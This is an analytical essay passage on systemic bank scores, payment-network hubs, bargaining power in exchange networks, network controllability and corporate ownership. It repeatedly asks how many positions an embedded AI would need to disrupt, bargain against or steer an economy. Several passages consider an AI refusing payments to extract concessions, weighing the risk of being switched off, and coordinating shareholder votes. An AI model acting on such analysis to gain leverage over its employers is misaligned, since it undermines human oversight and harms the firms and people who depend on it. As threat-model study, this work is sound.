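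Battiston and colleagues applied the measure to the institutions that borrowed from the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes between 2008 and 2010. The 22 that received most of the money formed a tightly connected group, and all of them were systemically important at the peak of the crisis. The loans between these institutions were not public, so the researchers inferred the links from shareholdings. Data on the loans might have shown a different distribution of losses.

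The Basel indicators also count both what a bank owes other financial firms and what they owe it. Those firms would lose the first amount if the bank failed, and the bank would lose the second if they failed. Because the two are averaged, a bank that mainly endangers others can score the same as one that others mainly endanger. Counting both makes some sense, because a lender in trouble may refuse to renew its loans and so harm its borrowers. But defaulting on debts and withdrawing loans are different kinds of harm, and the score doesn't show which one a bank could cause.

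Scores are also relative, so a bank's score can fall because other banks have grown. Between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024, total claims on financial firms in the sample grew by 46%, from €7.7 trillion to €11.3 trillion. If every bank had grown at that rate, no bank's score would have changed. Mok (2026) reports in *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores* that Chinese banks' combined scores passed those of American banks for the first time in 2026, when the American banks' scores fell in size and substitutability. Regulators can use the ranking to see which banks matter more than others, but not whether the whole system has become easier to break.

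The Committee chose indicators over network models because indicators cover many aspects of a bank's importance, are fairly simple and, in its judgement, are more robust than the models available. The contagion examples above lend some support to that judgement about robustness, since raising capital from 4.5% to 7% was enough to make a dangerous network safe. Network models also require data on what each bank owes every other bank, which is mostly confidential.

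### The core of the payment system

Banks are linked by payments as well as loans. *The topology of interbank payment flows* (Soramäki, Bech and colleagues, 2007) mapped the payments that American banks sent one another in a day over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's transfer system. On one day the network had more than 6,600 nodes and 70,000 links, but 66 banks and 181 links carried three-quarters of the value. At the network's centre were 25 banks, nearly all of which dealt directly with one another.

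This is some of the best evidence that a real dependence network rests on a few hubs. About 1% of the banks carried most of the money. Removing them wouldn't necessarily stop most payments for long, because customers could move to other banks and the central bank could step in. Soramäki and colleagues found that the network changed considerably just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so a map of the network on an ordinary day may not show what it would look like in a crisis.

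An embedded AI would be more likely to interrupt a service than to bankrupt a bank. If it refused to process payments, the bank would still have its capital, at least at first, but customers could not pay their suppliers. The substitutability category comes closest to measuring this kind of disruption, and it is the only category with a cap. In 2013 the Committee found that the category counted for more than intended at banks that dominate payments, underwriting or the safekeeping of assets, so it capped the category's score at 500 basis points, or 100 in the overall score.

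That is less than the cutoff of 130, so a bank that handled every payment in the sample and did nothing else would not make the list unless supervisors chose to add it. The Basel Committee had planned to use its next three-yearly review to look for a way to remove the cap. Its *G-SIB assessment methodology review process* (2021) replaced those reviews with continuous monitoring, and the cap still applies.

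### Evidence from bank failures

The direct way to test the scores would be to let banks with high and low scores fail and compare the damage. Governments prevent this by intervening when they expect a failure to spread, so researchers can mostly observe only which failures governments feared would spread.

The scoring had mixed results in March 2023. Credit Suisse was on the list, in the lowest bucket, when the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take it over that month. The authorities evidently agreed that its collapse would be dangerous. Silicon Valley Bank, which had failed in the United States a few days earlier, does not appear in the Basel Committee's samples, so it never had a score. Signature Bank failed within two days of it, and the American authorities guaranteed all deposits at both banks to stop the panic.

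Its failure spread mainly because depositors suspected that other banks had the same weaknesses, such as bonds that had lost value when interest rates rose and large uninsured deposits. A perfect map of loans between banks would probably not have shown this either. Haldane and May had warned that banks which all diversify in the same way become alike and can fail together.

In *Pitfalls in Systemic-Risk Scoring* (2019), Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon studied 119 banks and concluded that the scoring method severely distorts how much extra capital each must hold. One objection was that scores depend on things a bank doesn't control, such as exchange rates and other banks' actions. Their findings are relevant to whether the surcharges are fair and give banks good incentives. No one has tested whether a bank with a score of 300 would do twice as much harm as one with 150.

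### Looking smaller in December

The formula is public, so banks can calculate how a change in their business would affect their score. The next table uses the totals for the end of 2024 and assumes that everything else stays the same.

| Indicator | Reduction that lowers the overall score by one point |
|---|---|
| Assets that are hard to value | €1.1 billion |
| Debts to financial firms | €17 billion |
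| Securities outstanding | €30 billion |
| Total exposures | €56 billion |
| Privately negotiated derivatives, face value | €1,074 billion |

The last figure is less daunting than it looks, because the face value of a derivative is usually far more than the money at stake, and two banks can often cancel contracts that offset each other. Dropping below a boundary can also free a large amount of capital. A bank that scores 330 must hold extra capital equal to 2% of its risk-weighted assets, while one that scores 329 must hold 1.5%. For a bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that one-point drop reduces the requirement by €5 billion.

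Most indicators have been year-end values, so a bank could shrink in December and grow back in January. The Basel Committee's consultation paper *Global systemically important banks* (2024) calls this *window-dressing* and says it is unacceptable. Central Banking's *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that banks were making sizeable adjustments around the year-end, particularly in derivatives, and that the Committee's researchers attributed about half of the contractions they observed to window-dressing. Without it, up to 13 banks in the European Union would have faced closer supervision and higher capital requirements, according to a 2021 Bank for International Settlements paper cited in BusinessLIVE's *Regulator takes action against big banks manipulating capital rules* (2024).

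The industry disputes this. *GFMA IIF ISDA Response BCBS G SIB window dressing consultation*, a joint reply from three financial trade associations, denies that the proposal rests on robust evidence. The associations' members would bear the cost of stricter rules. Year-end dips can also have innocent causes, and the Committee's own estimate attributes about half of the contraction to window-dressing.

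In March 2024 the Basel Committee (2024) proposed basing most indicators on averages over the year. It saw benefits in using daily figures, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”*. If a bank cuts its derivatives by 20% for the last ten of 250 working days, its year-end figure falls by 20% but its daily average falls by only 0.8%. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on 16 October 2026, together with a consultation on the wider method.

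Some banks may actually have become less important. BusinessLIVE quotes a Committee study which found that the listed banks' role had shrunk in every category over a decade and that they "appear to have adjusted their balance sheets" once the framework existed. Regulators welcome that, but it makes the scores harder to use for locating hubs, because they partly reflect how banks have responded to having their capital requirements tied to them.

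### Using the list to count positions

The banking scheme is an unusually favourable case for finding hubs. Supervisors can demand confidential data, the banks are large and well known, and officials have spent more than a decade refining the method. Their method still adds up exposures and leaves room for human judgement. Anyone ranking positions across a whole economy would have less information and far more firms to compare.

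The most important banks are easy to identify approximately, because the list is public and the Committee publishes each bank's indicator values. An AI developer could choose 29 customers from the list without knowing anything else about the network. Learning which of them could do the most damage on a given day would be much harder, because that depends on who owes whom and how much capital each bank has left.

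The score applies to a whole banking group, which contains many companies and systems, and separate rules govern oversight of banks' technology suppliers. Even a perfect ranking of banks would therefore not show which positions inside them an AI system would have to hold.

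## Why a central position can lack bargaining power

The Basel score, the breakdown thresholds and the Hungarian risk index all estimate how much harm follows when a node stops working, not what the node's holder could get from others by threatening to stop it. Sociologists have studied that kind of power in laboratory experiments for more than 40 years, and one of their best-known findings is that the most central person in a network can have a weak bargaining position.

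### Dividing 24 points

*Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016) describes the standard experimental design, which Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi developed in *The distribution of power in exchange networks* (1983). Each participant receives a random position in a fixed network and keeps it throughout. Two linked participants divide a fixed number of points if they agree on a split before time runs out, and otherwise get nothing. Each person can usually close only one deal per round. Because the assignment is random, researchers can treat lasting differences in earnings as differences in the power of the positions.

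Cook and colleagues ran their experiment on a line of five people, A–B–C–B–A, in which each link was worth 24 points. The two As could also deal with each other, but for only eight points. C is the most central by the usual measures, since C is closest to everyone else and lies on the largest number of shortest paths between the others. Participants knew little about the rest of the network, which limited how much ideas about fairness affected the bargaining.

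The Bs did best. *Power and Centrality* (Bonacich, 1987) reproduces results in which a B kept an average of 14.0 points in a deal with C and 15.4 in a deal with an A. That left C with about 10 points and A with fewer than nine. In computer simulations of the same line, the Bs kept about 17 and 18 points. In simulations of networks with 7, 10 and 13 members, the centre also did worse than the members one step from the edge.

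Five people can form at most two pairs, so at least one person is left out in every round. Borch and Girard's *Predicting Patterns of Exchange in Economic Exchange Networks* lists the possible outcomes, in which the person left out is C or one of the As, but never a B. C can pair with either B, but each B can also turn to an A who has no other good option. To avoid being left out, C has to offer a B better terms than the A does.

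Borch and Girard also ran the plain line, without the eight-point deal. In the first deal of a round, a B earned 17.5 points on average. If the other B was then left with an A and C, that B earned 18.8. If C had already paired off, leaving only a B and an A, the B earned 13.9. The A had no other partner in either case, but in the second case the B had none either. B's power over A therefore depended on C, with whom A had no link. The sample was small (12 for this network), but the fall to 13.9 was statistically significant.

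### Deals that exclude and deals that support

In the line of five, one deal rules out another. Other kinds of exchange support one another. For example, a person has to hear a piece of news before she can pass it on, so it helps to know people who hear a lot. Bonacich notes that in experiments where people could communicate only along fixed lines, the most central person typically became the leader. He proposed one formula for both situations:

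c = α(I − βM)^(−1) M1

M is the network's matrix, with a one for each pair of linked members and zeros elsewhere. The 1 after it is a column of ones, so M1 is the list of everyone's degrees. I is the identity matrix, and α only changes the scale. The formula is easier to read one member at a time:

score of member i = sum of (α + β × score of j), over all neighbours j

The parameter β therefore sets how much a neighbour's score counts and whether it raises or lowers a position's own score. The table gives the scores for the line of five when α is 1.

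| Position | β = +0.4 | β = 0 | β = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.46 | 1 | 0.38 |
| B | 6.15 | 2 | 1.54 |
| C | 6.92 | 2 | 0.77 |

When β is positive, well-connected neighbours raise a member's score. If each person who receives a message has a 40% chance of passing it to any given contact, C's score of 6.92 is the average number of messages that C sets off, directly or indirectly. When β is zero, a member's score is their degree.

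When β is negative, strong neighbours lower a member's score. The first step in calculating the score is to subtract 0.4 times the neighbours' combined degree from each member's own degree, which gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for A, 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 for B and 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 for C. The full formula then adds back part of the score for members two steps away, subtracts for those three steps away, and so on, but the first step already gives the right ranking. C loses its advantage because its neighbours have other people to deal with.

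The map alone doesn't show whether β should be positive or negative, so the analyst has to work out how the exchanges affect one another. The size of β is harder to choose. In the line of five, B outranks C at every negative value that Bonacich's method allows, but B's lead is only 6% at −0.1, whereas C's score falls to zero at −0.5. Rodan (2020), in *Choosing the 'β' Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure*, found that the choice hardly matters in dense networks with few single-link members, but does matter in sparse networks with many, such as the town of twelve firms. According to RDocumentation, a guide to statistical software, the scores can be unstable, especially when β is negative.

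The formula also fails on one of Cook's own networks. In this seven-person network, the centre is linked to three people, each of whom is also linked to a different person at the edge. Each member's neighbours have twice as many links in total as the member does, so changing β multiplies every score by the same factor. The centre therefore always ranks first, although the three people around it earned more in the simulation. Bonacich got the right ranking only by making the links to the edge one-way, a change he calls ad hoc.

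### Counting paths

Markovsky, Willer and Patton proposed a different measure in 1988, the *graph-theoretic power index*. A direct partner is an advantage. A partner's other partner, two steps away, is a competitor. Someone three steps away is helpful again, because that person may draw the competitor off. The *Zoo of Centralities*, an online encyclopedia of network measures, gives the formula, which adds paths with an odd number of links and subtracts those with an even number:

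index = (paths of length 1) − (paths of length 2) + (paths of length 3) − …

For each length, it counts only paths that don't share any node apart from the starting point.

| Position in the line of five | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The index also ranks the network of seven correctly, giving 2 to the people around the centre and 0 to everyone else. But in a line of four, A–B–B–A, it gives every position a score of 1, even though the Bs in such a line had a small advantage in Borch and Girard's experiment, earning 14.1 of 24 points in deals with the As. Bonacich's formula with a negative β does rank the Bs higher.

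Later versions took account of how likely each position is to be left out. Markovsky and three colleagues used this in 1993 to separate *strong-power* networks, where some members can take far more than others, from *weak-power* networks, where profits are more even. Other versions added a measure of *resistance*, which reflects how hard a person should fight an offer:

resistance = (best hope − offer) / (offer − result without a deal)

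Emanuelson explains that the two sides are predicted to agree where their resistance is equal. Suppose B hopes for all 24 points and could get 12 elsewhere, while A hopes for 12 and could get nothing elsewhere. If B gets 18 and A gets 6, each is 6 points below their best hope and 6 above their fallback. Each side's resistance is then 6/6 = 1, so this is the predicted deal.

Researchers have tested these theories against each other several times. Neuhofer and colleagues report that Willer and Emanuelson compared ten of them in 2008, and that a version of the path index with resistance predicted earnings best. An earlier test had favoured a more complicated version that also used degree. Willer helped create the original index and several of its successors, so the 2008 result would be more convincing if someone else had run the test.

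### What each side could get elsewhere

Economists and computer scientists have approached the same problem through the theory of bargaining. John Nash proposed in 1950 that two people should each receive what they could get without a deal, then split the rest equally:

share = own alternative + ½ × (total − own alternative − partner's alternative)

In a network, each person's alternative depends on other people's deals. *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks* (2009) defines this alternative as the most a person could keep after luring away another neighbour by matching what that neighbour already earns. In a *balanced outcome*, every pair splits equally what their deal yields beyond their two alternatives, and no two neighbours who aren't paired with each other could both gain by making a deal.

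In the line of four, the balanced outcome gives each B 16 points and each A eight. A B could trade with the other B instead, but it would have to match the 16 points the other B already gets, leaving itself eight. An A has no other partner, so its alternative is worth zero. The A and B in each pair split the remaining 24 − 8 − 0 = 16 points equally, so the B gets 8 + 8 = 16 and the A gets 0 + 8 = 8.

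*A Natural Dynamics for Bargaining on Exchange Networks* (2009) traces this idea from Nash through Cook and Yamagishi to Kleinberg and Tardos, whose *Balanced outcomes in social exchange networks* (2008) characterised the solutions computationally. *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks* (2010) gives examples of networks with one balanced outcome, several or none. There is none, for instance, when three people can all deal with one another but only one deal can be made, and it produces 24 points. To keep the third person from breaking up the deal, every pair would have to hold at least 24 points between them, which requires 36 points in total.

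In *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks*, Rong and Tang (2026) object that the Bs' threat in the line of four is not credible. If a B broke with its A, it would become one end of a line of three, where the other B could make it compete with the other A. In theory, the B that made the threat would end up with nothing. They therefore count as a person's alternative only what that person would get in some stable outcome after the link between the two bargainers is removed. By this standard, neither an A nor a B in the line of four has a usable alternative, so they split the points equally.

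Borch and Girard's results fall between the two theories' predictions. The table shows how many of the 24 points a B receives. The last two rows come from the line of five after one pair had left.

| Network | Balanced outcome | Rong and Tang's solution | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of four | 16 | 12 | 14.1 |
| Line of five | 24 | 24 | 17.5 |
| Line of three (A–B–C) | 24 | 24 | 18.8 |
| A single pair | 12 | 12 | 13.9 |

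In the line of five, both theories give the Bs everything, because whoever is left out would accept even one point. In the experiment, the Bs settled for less. One explanation, from Buskens and Van de Rijt's work on the order of deals (summarised by Neuhofer and colleagues), is that people who expect to lose power once others pair off may settle early for a more even split. Concern for fairness could have the same effect. Cook and Yamagishi's version of the balanced outcome came ninth of ten in the 2008 comparison, so the theory is better at explaining why alternatives matter than at predicting the size of the advantage.

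### Charging for passage

In these experiments, people bargain only with their neighbours. But many intermediaries, such as hauliers, payment processors and brokers, earn money from trade between other people. *Trading in Networks* (Choi, Galeotti and Goyal, 2017) models this case, with each intermediary posting a price for letting goods pass.

If two intermediaries offer alternative routes, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to zero. A single intermediary with no rival can charge almost the full value of the trade. If a trade must pass through two intermediaries in turn, each may ask too much. If each demands 60 for a trade worth 100, the trade doesn't happen and neither earns anything. In the experiments, the intermediaries that earned the large shares were *critical*, meaning they were on every possible path between the buyer and the seller.

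An intermediary can have high betweenness without being critical. If a second haulier with the same two links as the first opens in the town of twelve firms, each has a betweenness of 14 instead of 28, still far more than any shop or farm. But goods can now bypass either haulier, so neither is critical, and competition could drive their fees towards zero. Betweenness may still help predict fragmentation, but it's a poor guide to what either haulier can charge.

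The original haulier also shows how much depends on the type of exchange. If it carries goods that have no other route, it's critical and can charge a great deal, which makes its position one of the strongest in town. But if the firms play the game with one deal per round, the bank could pair with a shop and the wholesaler with a farm, leaving the haulier with nobody. Its position is then among the weakest, with a path index of 0, compared with 7 for the bank and 4 for the wholesaler.

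Networks can also change in response to what intermediaries charge. In *Brokerage* (2022), Choi, Goyal and Moisan let participants choose their own links under two pricing rules. When only critical intermediaries could earn fees, the theory predicted networks of connected loops, which let people bypass any one broker. When fees followed betweenness, it predicted hubs with far more links than anyone else, and inequality that rose sharply as the group grew. The participants built networks in line with both predictions. People who can add links thus tend to remove positions that give others leverage over them, as happened with Nexperia.

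### From the laboratory to firms and states

All the evidence in Neuhofer and colleagues' survey comes from laboratories. They report that most of the theories can't handle more than about 12 people, because the calculations become too long. A method for cutting larger networks into manageable pieces seems to work only where links are sparse. Borch and Girard's method works on networks of any size, but it predicts who will deal first rather than how much they will earn. These tools therefore can't rank the positions in a national economy.

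The limit of one deal per round is probably the biggest difference from ordinary business. A wholesaler that sells to one shop can usually sell to the next one too. If everyone in the line of five could deal with all their neighbours in every round, nobody would be left out and the Bs would lose their advantage. The results apply more directly where capacity is scarce or a customer awards a single contract. A factory with one free production slot, for example, can make two customers compete for it.

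The standard experiment also makes every deal equally valuable and every failure equally damaging. In 1978, Cook and Emerson gave all participants the same number of possible partners but made deals with one participant worth more. That participant earned more, and the gap persisted, while in a network with equal values the differences became very small. Bonacich warns that his measure could be very misleading unless members are alike in everything except their links, and firms rarely are.

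Weaker parties can also organise. In a 1984 experiment by Cook and Gillmore, the two weaker members of a network of three could form a coalition against the stronger one. They often did so, especially when the imbalance was large, and the coalition then got nearly as much as the stronger member. Customers of a dominant supplier might do the same by negotiating together, so that the supplier could no longer play them off against each other.

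Firms and governments also do each other favours without negotiating what they will get in return. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* predicted that people would use their power less in such relationships, and an experiment partly supported the prediction. States can also change the rules, as the Dutch authorities did with Nexperia, but participants in the standard design cannot.

Some historical evidence suggests that the distinction between centrality and power also matters outside the laboratory. Bonacich describes a study he did with Roy of American railroads in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, which treated companies as linked if they shared directors. The powerful railroads were at the centres of separate business communities, while the most central railroads in the whole network were not particularly important. The study supports his formula only indirectly because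 it used a different measure of centrality, and one industry can't show how common the pattern is.

The laboratory results are therefore weak evidence about how much a firm in a given position would gain. They are stronger evidence that bargaining power depends on each partner's alternatives, because the experiments changed those alternatives while leaving much else the same, and earnings changed as expected. A central position increases bargaining power only by giving the holder more alternatives or leaving its partners with fewer.

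Nash's rule shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a warehouse and the supplier of its scheduling system jointly gain 100 a month by working together. The table shows the supplier's share under four sets of alternatives, where a negative number is a loss.

| Warehouse's result without a deal | Supplier's result without a deal | Supplier's share |
|---|---|---|
| 90 (a rival system is nearly as good) | 0 | 5 |
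| 0 (it goes back to paper at no loss) | 0 | 50 |
| −200 (deliveries stop) | 0 | 150 |
| −200 (deliveries stop) | −200 | 50 |

In the third row, the supplier can demand more than the whole gain from the arrangement, because the warehouse would pay to avoid the loss. The supplier's degree and betweenness don't affect how much it can demand. A supplier to 10,000 warehouses that could all switch tomorrow would get 5 from each, while one with a single captive customer would get 150.

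The fourth row matters most for an embedded AI that bargains on its own behalf. If its employer would respond to a refusal by switching it off for good, and it has aims it could then no longer pursue, the system also loses by refusing. The more it would lose, the smaller its share, even if the warehouse can't manage without it. If people would mistake its refusal for an ordinary fault, it gains nothing by bargaining, because nobody knows it has made a demand.

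## How many nodes it takes to steer a network

Someone who refuses to work can stop a network or perhaps extract a concession. Steering it is more ambitious because the person has to bring the whole network to a chosen state, such as a certain amount of stock in each shop and credit at each farm. Stopping and steering can take very different numbers of nodes, and some of the networks that are easiest to break are the hardest to steer.

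### Counting inputs

Engineers call a system *controllable* if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Liu, Slotine and Barabási, in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), worked out how many nodes need an independent input for a whole network to be controllable. They call these *driver nodes*. In their model, each node has a quantity, such as a shop's stock, which changes at a rate that depends on the nodes with links to it:

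rate of change at node i = sum of (link strength × quantity at j), over all nodes j that link to i, plus any outside input

Links in this section point from the influencing node to the node it influences, the reverse of the dependence arrows used earlier.

Suppose a hub links to nine leaves, and an outsider controls only the hub. Suppose also that one leaf gains two units whenever another gains three. Then three times the first leaf's quantity minus twice the second's stays constant, whatever the outsider does to the hub. The outsider can raise or lower both leaves together, but can't raise one while lowering the other. To set all ten quantities freely, the outsider needs inputs at the hub and at eight of the leaves.

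For larger networks, Liu and colleagues used a *matching*, which is a set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. In effect, each node may steer at most one other node, and at most one other node may steer it. A *maximum matching* is the largest such set, and any node that none of its links points to needs an input. *Optimality of Fast Matching Algorithms for Random Networks* (2015) gives the rule as

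inputs needed = the larger of 1 and (N − number of links in the maximum matching)

where N is the number of nodes. All nine links in the star start at the hub, so a matching can contain only one of them, and the star needs 10 − 1 = 9 inputs. The table compares it with two other networks of ten nodes.

| Network of ten nodes | Removals that leave no links | Links in the maximum matching | Inputs for full control |
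|---|---|---|---|
| Star, hub pointing to nine leaves | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Chain, each node pointing to the next | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Ring, each node pointing to the next | 5 | 10 | 1 |

In the town of twelve firms, influence runs from the bank to the shops and the haulier, from the haulier to the wholesaler, and from the wholesaler to the farms. Only three firms have outgoing links, so the maximum matching has three links and full control takes nine inputs. By contrast, removing just two firms can leave the rest with no links. Any of 21 different sets of nine firms would work as the inputs. The bank is in all of them, because nothing points to it, and the wholesaler is in none, because the haulier can always steer it. *Control contribution identifies top driver nodes in complex networks* (2019) describes the same unevenness between nodes in networks generally.

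This calculation is much easier than finding the smallest dismantling set. The review *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that a computer can find a maximum matching without trying every combination of nodes. The calculation also doesn't require the strengths of the links, because a network that is controllable for one choice of strengths is controllable for nearly all of them. Engineers call this property *structural controllability*.

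### Real networks and their hubs

Liu and colleagues applied the rule to 37 real networks. The table shows six of them, with rounded counts. The last column gives the result after they rewired each network at random, keeping only its numbers of nodes and links.

| Network | Nodes | Nodes that need an input | Share | Share after random rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 4,290 | 96.5% | 8.3% |
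| US corporate ownership | 7,253 | 5,950 | 82.0% | 48.0% |
| Web pages | 325,729 | 220,500 | 67.7% | 1.2% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 1,590 | 32.5% | 39.6% |
| Citations between papers | 34,546 | 8,010 | 23.2% | 0.003% |
| People in a manufacturing organisation | 77 | 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Albert's group broke a web sample of the same size by removing 6.7% of its pages, a tenth of the share that needs inputs here. But steering doesn't always take more nodes than breaking. CoreHD had to remove 39.1% of the papers to break a citation network of this size, while only 23.2% need inputs to steer it. In theory, a single input is enough to steer the manufacturing organisation, where each person has about 29 outgoing links.

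The uneven spread of links explains most of the high figures. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the web's links but kept each page's numbers of incoming and outgoing links, the share needing inputs barely moved, from 67.7% to 62.2%. They also derived approximate formulas for large networks with many links per node, where *k* is the average degree and γ (gamma) the exponent:

homogeneous network: share needing inputs ≈ e^(−k/2)

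scale-free network: share needing inputs ≈ e^(−(k/2) × (1 − 1/(γ − 1)))

With an average degree of ten, these give about 0.7% for a homogeneous network, 8% for an exponent of 3 and 19% for an exponent of 2.5. As the exponent approaches 2, the share approaches 100%. In this model, the huge hubs that make such networks easy to break also make them nearly impossible to steer, because each hub leaves so many neighbours without a separate source of influence. *Effect of correlations on network controllability* (Pósfai, Liu and colleagues, 2013) found that how tightly the nodes cluster into groups had no discernible effect on the number of inputs.

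Driver nodes also tend not to be hubs. Liu and colleagues found that in two kinds of artificial network, driver nodes were significantly more common among the third of nodes with the fewest links than among the third with the most. In real networks, the average degree of driver nodes was below or close to the network's average. A node with many incoming links usually has one of them in the matching and so doesn't need an input, while a node with no incoming links always does.

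A driver node can be a weak position. A leaf in the star needs an input only because nothing else can move it separately from the other leaves, and whoever holds that leaf controls nothing else.

### How one input could be enough

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, accept the mathematics but object to the model's assumption that a node's quantity stays where it is until something pushes it. Real quantities usually drift back by themselves, as when molecules degrade or a neuron returns to its resting rate. Mathematically, this is equivalent to linking each node to itself. These self-links share no starting or ending nodes, so they form a matching of size N, and the number of inputs needed falls to one for any network.

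One signal can steer two shops separately if changes in their stock fade at different rates. Suppose a change in shop A's stock fades by half every day, and one in shop B's by half every two days. On Monday, a signal raises both by 16 units. By Wednesday, A is up by four and B by eight. A second signal then lowers both by four, which leaves A where it started and B four units higher than it started.

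The method needs much larger signals when the two rates are similar. If A kept 25% of the change until Wednesday and B kept 26%, the first signal would have to raise both by 400 units for the same result. Cowan and colleagues call such systems "almost uncontrollable". They accept that one input is enough mathematically but consider it impractical, and they see this as a reason to doubt the whole approach. Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, likewise found that the energy needed for control depends strongly on the number of driver nodes, and that control is feasible when every node has a direct input.

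Reaching a state is also easier than keeping it. By Friday, shop B's extra four units will have shrunk to two. Cowan and colleagues point out that holding several quantities at chosen values takes at least as many independent inputs as there are quantities. Keeping the star's nine leaves at nine chosen levels would therefore take nine inputs, even with self-links.

### Inputs and positions

An input is a signal, which may have to enter the network at many nodes. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) notes that the number of nodes receiving signals can exceed the number of signals by any amount. Cowan and colleagues show that their single input has to reach a set of nodes from which every other node is downstream. In the town, the input has to reach only the bank. If ten firms had no links between them, it would have to reach all ten. An AI developer that sent the same instruction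 to copies of its system in those ten firms would be using one input through ten positions.

The star needs nine inputs because the hub influences all the leaves in fixed proportions. But a bank that decides each loan separately isn't bound this way, and an AI system that made those decisions could treat nine customers in nine different ways from one position. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* models something similar by placing the quantities on the links instead of the nodes, which makes scale-free networks easier to control. The number of positions an embedded AI would need therefore depends on how much discretion each one gives it. An AI system that sets a single interest rate for everyone has far less control over individual firms than one that approves each loan.

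Full control is also more than most purposes require. Someone who only wants the town's six shops to order less can tighten credit at the bank, and all of them will cut their orders together. Steering a few chosen firms is a goal between these two. Without self-links, one input at the bank can steer the bank, one shop, the wholesaler and one farm independently, because each is a different number of links away and so responds after a different delay. Two shops are the same distance from the bank, so the second needs its own input, and setting the levels of all six shops independently takes six inputs.

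### Do well-connected people start large cascades?

These models assume that each node responds in proportion to a push, but people often ignore an example set by one friend and follow it when two friends set it. For decades, marketing researchers have supposed that a well-connected minority shapes what everyone else buys and thinks. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, tested this idea by simulating populations of 10,000 people, each of whom adopts something new once a certain share of their contacts has done so. They started with one adopter, either an average person or one of the *influentials*, the 10% who directly influence the most others, and compared how many people followed.

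When people had three contacts on average, an influential directly influenced about six people but started cascades barely larger than anyone else's. This is partly because, at the average threshold of 18%, a person with five contacts adopts as soon as one of them does, but a person with six waits for a second. Large cascades therefore spread mainly through people who are easy to influence. Almost anyone can start a large cascade if enough of these people are linked to one another, but otherwise nobody can. Watts and Dodds compare this to a forest fire, whose size people don't attribute to the spark that started it.

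They looked for exceptions and found some. When they made influence much more unequal, so that the most influential person reached 119 others instead of 12, influentials could start cascades more than ten times the average size, but only where the network was barely connected enough for large cascades to occur. In another version, each contact had an independent chance of passing the behaviour on, as with a disease. Influentials then never started cascades in proportion to the number of people they influenced directly, even with the more unequal distribution of influence.

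The simulations may not apply to an AI system that advises thousands of people. Watts and Dodds knew of no study in which one person directly influenced more than 100 others, and they deliberately excluded mass media, though such a system may be more like mass media than like a well-connected friend. A cascade is also a crude way to steer a network, because whoever starts one chooses what spreads but has little control over who adopts it or where it stops.

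### Who controls the largest companies?

Ownership gives a more direct kind of control, since a majority shareholder can replace managers who disobey. *The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) uses 2007 data to trace the owners of 43,060 transnational corporations, including those who held shares through other companies. The resulting network had about 600,000 members. The paper's main measure gives complete control of a company to anyone with more than half of its shares, and none to the other shareholders. If a family owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a manufacturer, the family has a claim on 36% of the manufacturer's profits but complete control of the manufacturer.

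By this measure, 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the corporations' combined revenue, and the top 50 held almost 40%. A group of 147 corporations, most of them financial, also held nearly 40%. They belonged to a core of about 1,300 companies that own one another directly or indirectly. The result changed little under two other rules for converting shares into control, one of which gave every shareholder control in proportion to their shares. Under those rules, 80% of the control was held by 763 and 648 shareholders.

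Liu and colleagues found that 82% of the firms in an American ownership network need their own input. That seems to conflict with these figures, but the two studies used different data and, more importantly, different definitions of control. A parent company with majority stakes in nine subsidiaries forms a star, so the matching rule requires nine inputs. Vitali and colleagues count one controller, because the parent can give each subsidiary a different order.

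Their measure records how much a shareholder could influence, even if the shareholder never tries. They acknowledge a long debate over whether financial institutions use the control that their shares confer. In one study they cite, a Fidelity fund voted against management only 33% of the time, while 11 other funds did so more than 60% of the time on average. Faust (2014), in *Global Corporate Control*, criticised the popular reading that 147 financial groups run the world. He argued that investors' interests differ from case to case and that investors don't always have the will or energy to influence management.

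That may be changing. *The architecture of power* (Glattfelder, 2019) reports that some scholars expect even funds that only track the market to become more active, and gives the example of BlackRock pressing energy companies to assess their climate risks. Potential control didn't make its holders secure. Lehman Brothers ranked 34th in the world for it in the 2007 data and failed the following year.

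Vitali and colleagues knew of no study that showed whether the core had ever acted as a bloc. Without such coordination, the figure of 737 comes from adding up the separate powers of shareholders who may want opposite things. An AI system that cast all their votes could coordinate them, but it would first need 737 positions in which its employers let it vote as it chose.

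## Which positions AI systems hold today

The number of positions AI systems already hold depends on whether one counts the companies that provide AI, the organisations that use it, the functions those organisations have delegated to it, or the copies running at a given moment. These four totals can differ widely.

Suppose one developer sells a model to 400 firms. At 380 of them, it drafts emails and summarises documents, and staff decide what to do with the results. The other 20 let it approve and pay invoices without human approval. At peak times, 6,000 copies run at once.

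| What one counts | Number | What the number helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 1 | How many separate companies could cause a fault or withdraw the service |
| Organisations using the model | 400 | How widely the effects would spread |
| Delegated functions | 20 | How many positions the model holds |
| Running copies | 6,000 | How much work the model can do at once |

The developer is a hub with 400 links, but its model has authority in only 5% of the firms it serves, so the number of links doesn't show how many positions the model holds. The number of copies doesn't show this either, because 50 copies that pay one firm's invoices together hold one position.

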